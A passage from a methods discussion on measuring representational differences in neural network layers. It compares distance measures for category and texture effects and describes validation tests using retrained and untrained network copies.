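Half the measures in the table show a larger effect of category, and half show a larger effect of texture. The results differ because category determines which unit responds more, while texture determines how strongly both respond. Category has the larger effect if we divide each pattern by its length or subtract its across-unit mean. If we subtract the mean pattern before dividing by length, response strength affects the result again and texture has the larger effect.

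The researcher can also intervene on a network in the way Grujičić recommends for brains. For example, they can shorten the fur patterns to the length of the metal ones and run the rest of the network. If the output hardly changes, later layers make little use of the difference in length, which supports cosine distance. If the output changes a lot, Euclidean distance is the better choice, unless the new lengths are unusual enough to disrupt the network by themselves.

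The method also needs to be tested on layers where the answer is known, ideally before the researcher sees the results for the layer under study. The researcher can train three copies of the network on the same images, one to classify category, one to classify texture and one to classify both. In the last hidden layer, a suitable measure should show a larger effect of category in the first copy and of texture in the second. The copy trained on both checks for the bias towards easy features that Lampinen and colleagues found. An untrained copy shows how much of the result comes from the images and the architecture alone.

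The researcher should report the results for every measure tried, with confidence intervals from resampling the images and retraining the network, and identify which operation changes the conclusion. For the two-unit layer, the researcher would report that texture has the larger effect on Euclidean distances because fur triples the length of the patterns, but that category has the larger effect once the patterns are scaled to equal length.
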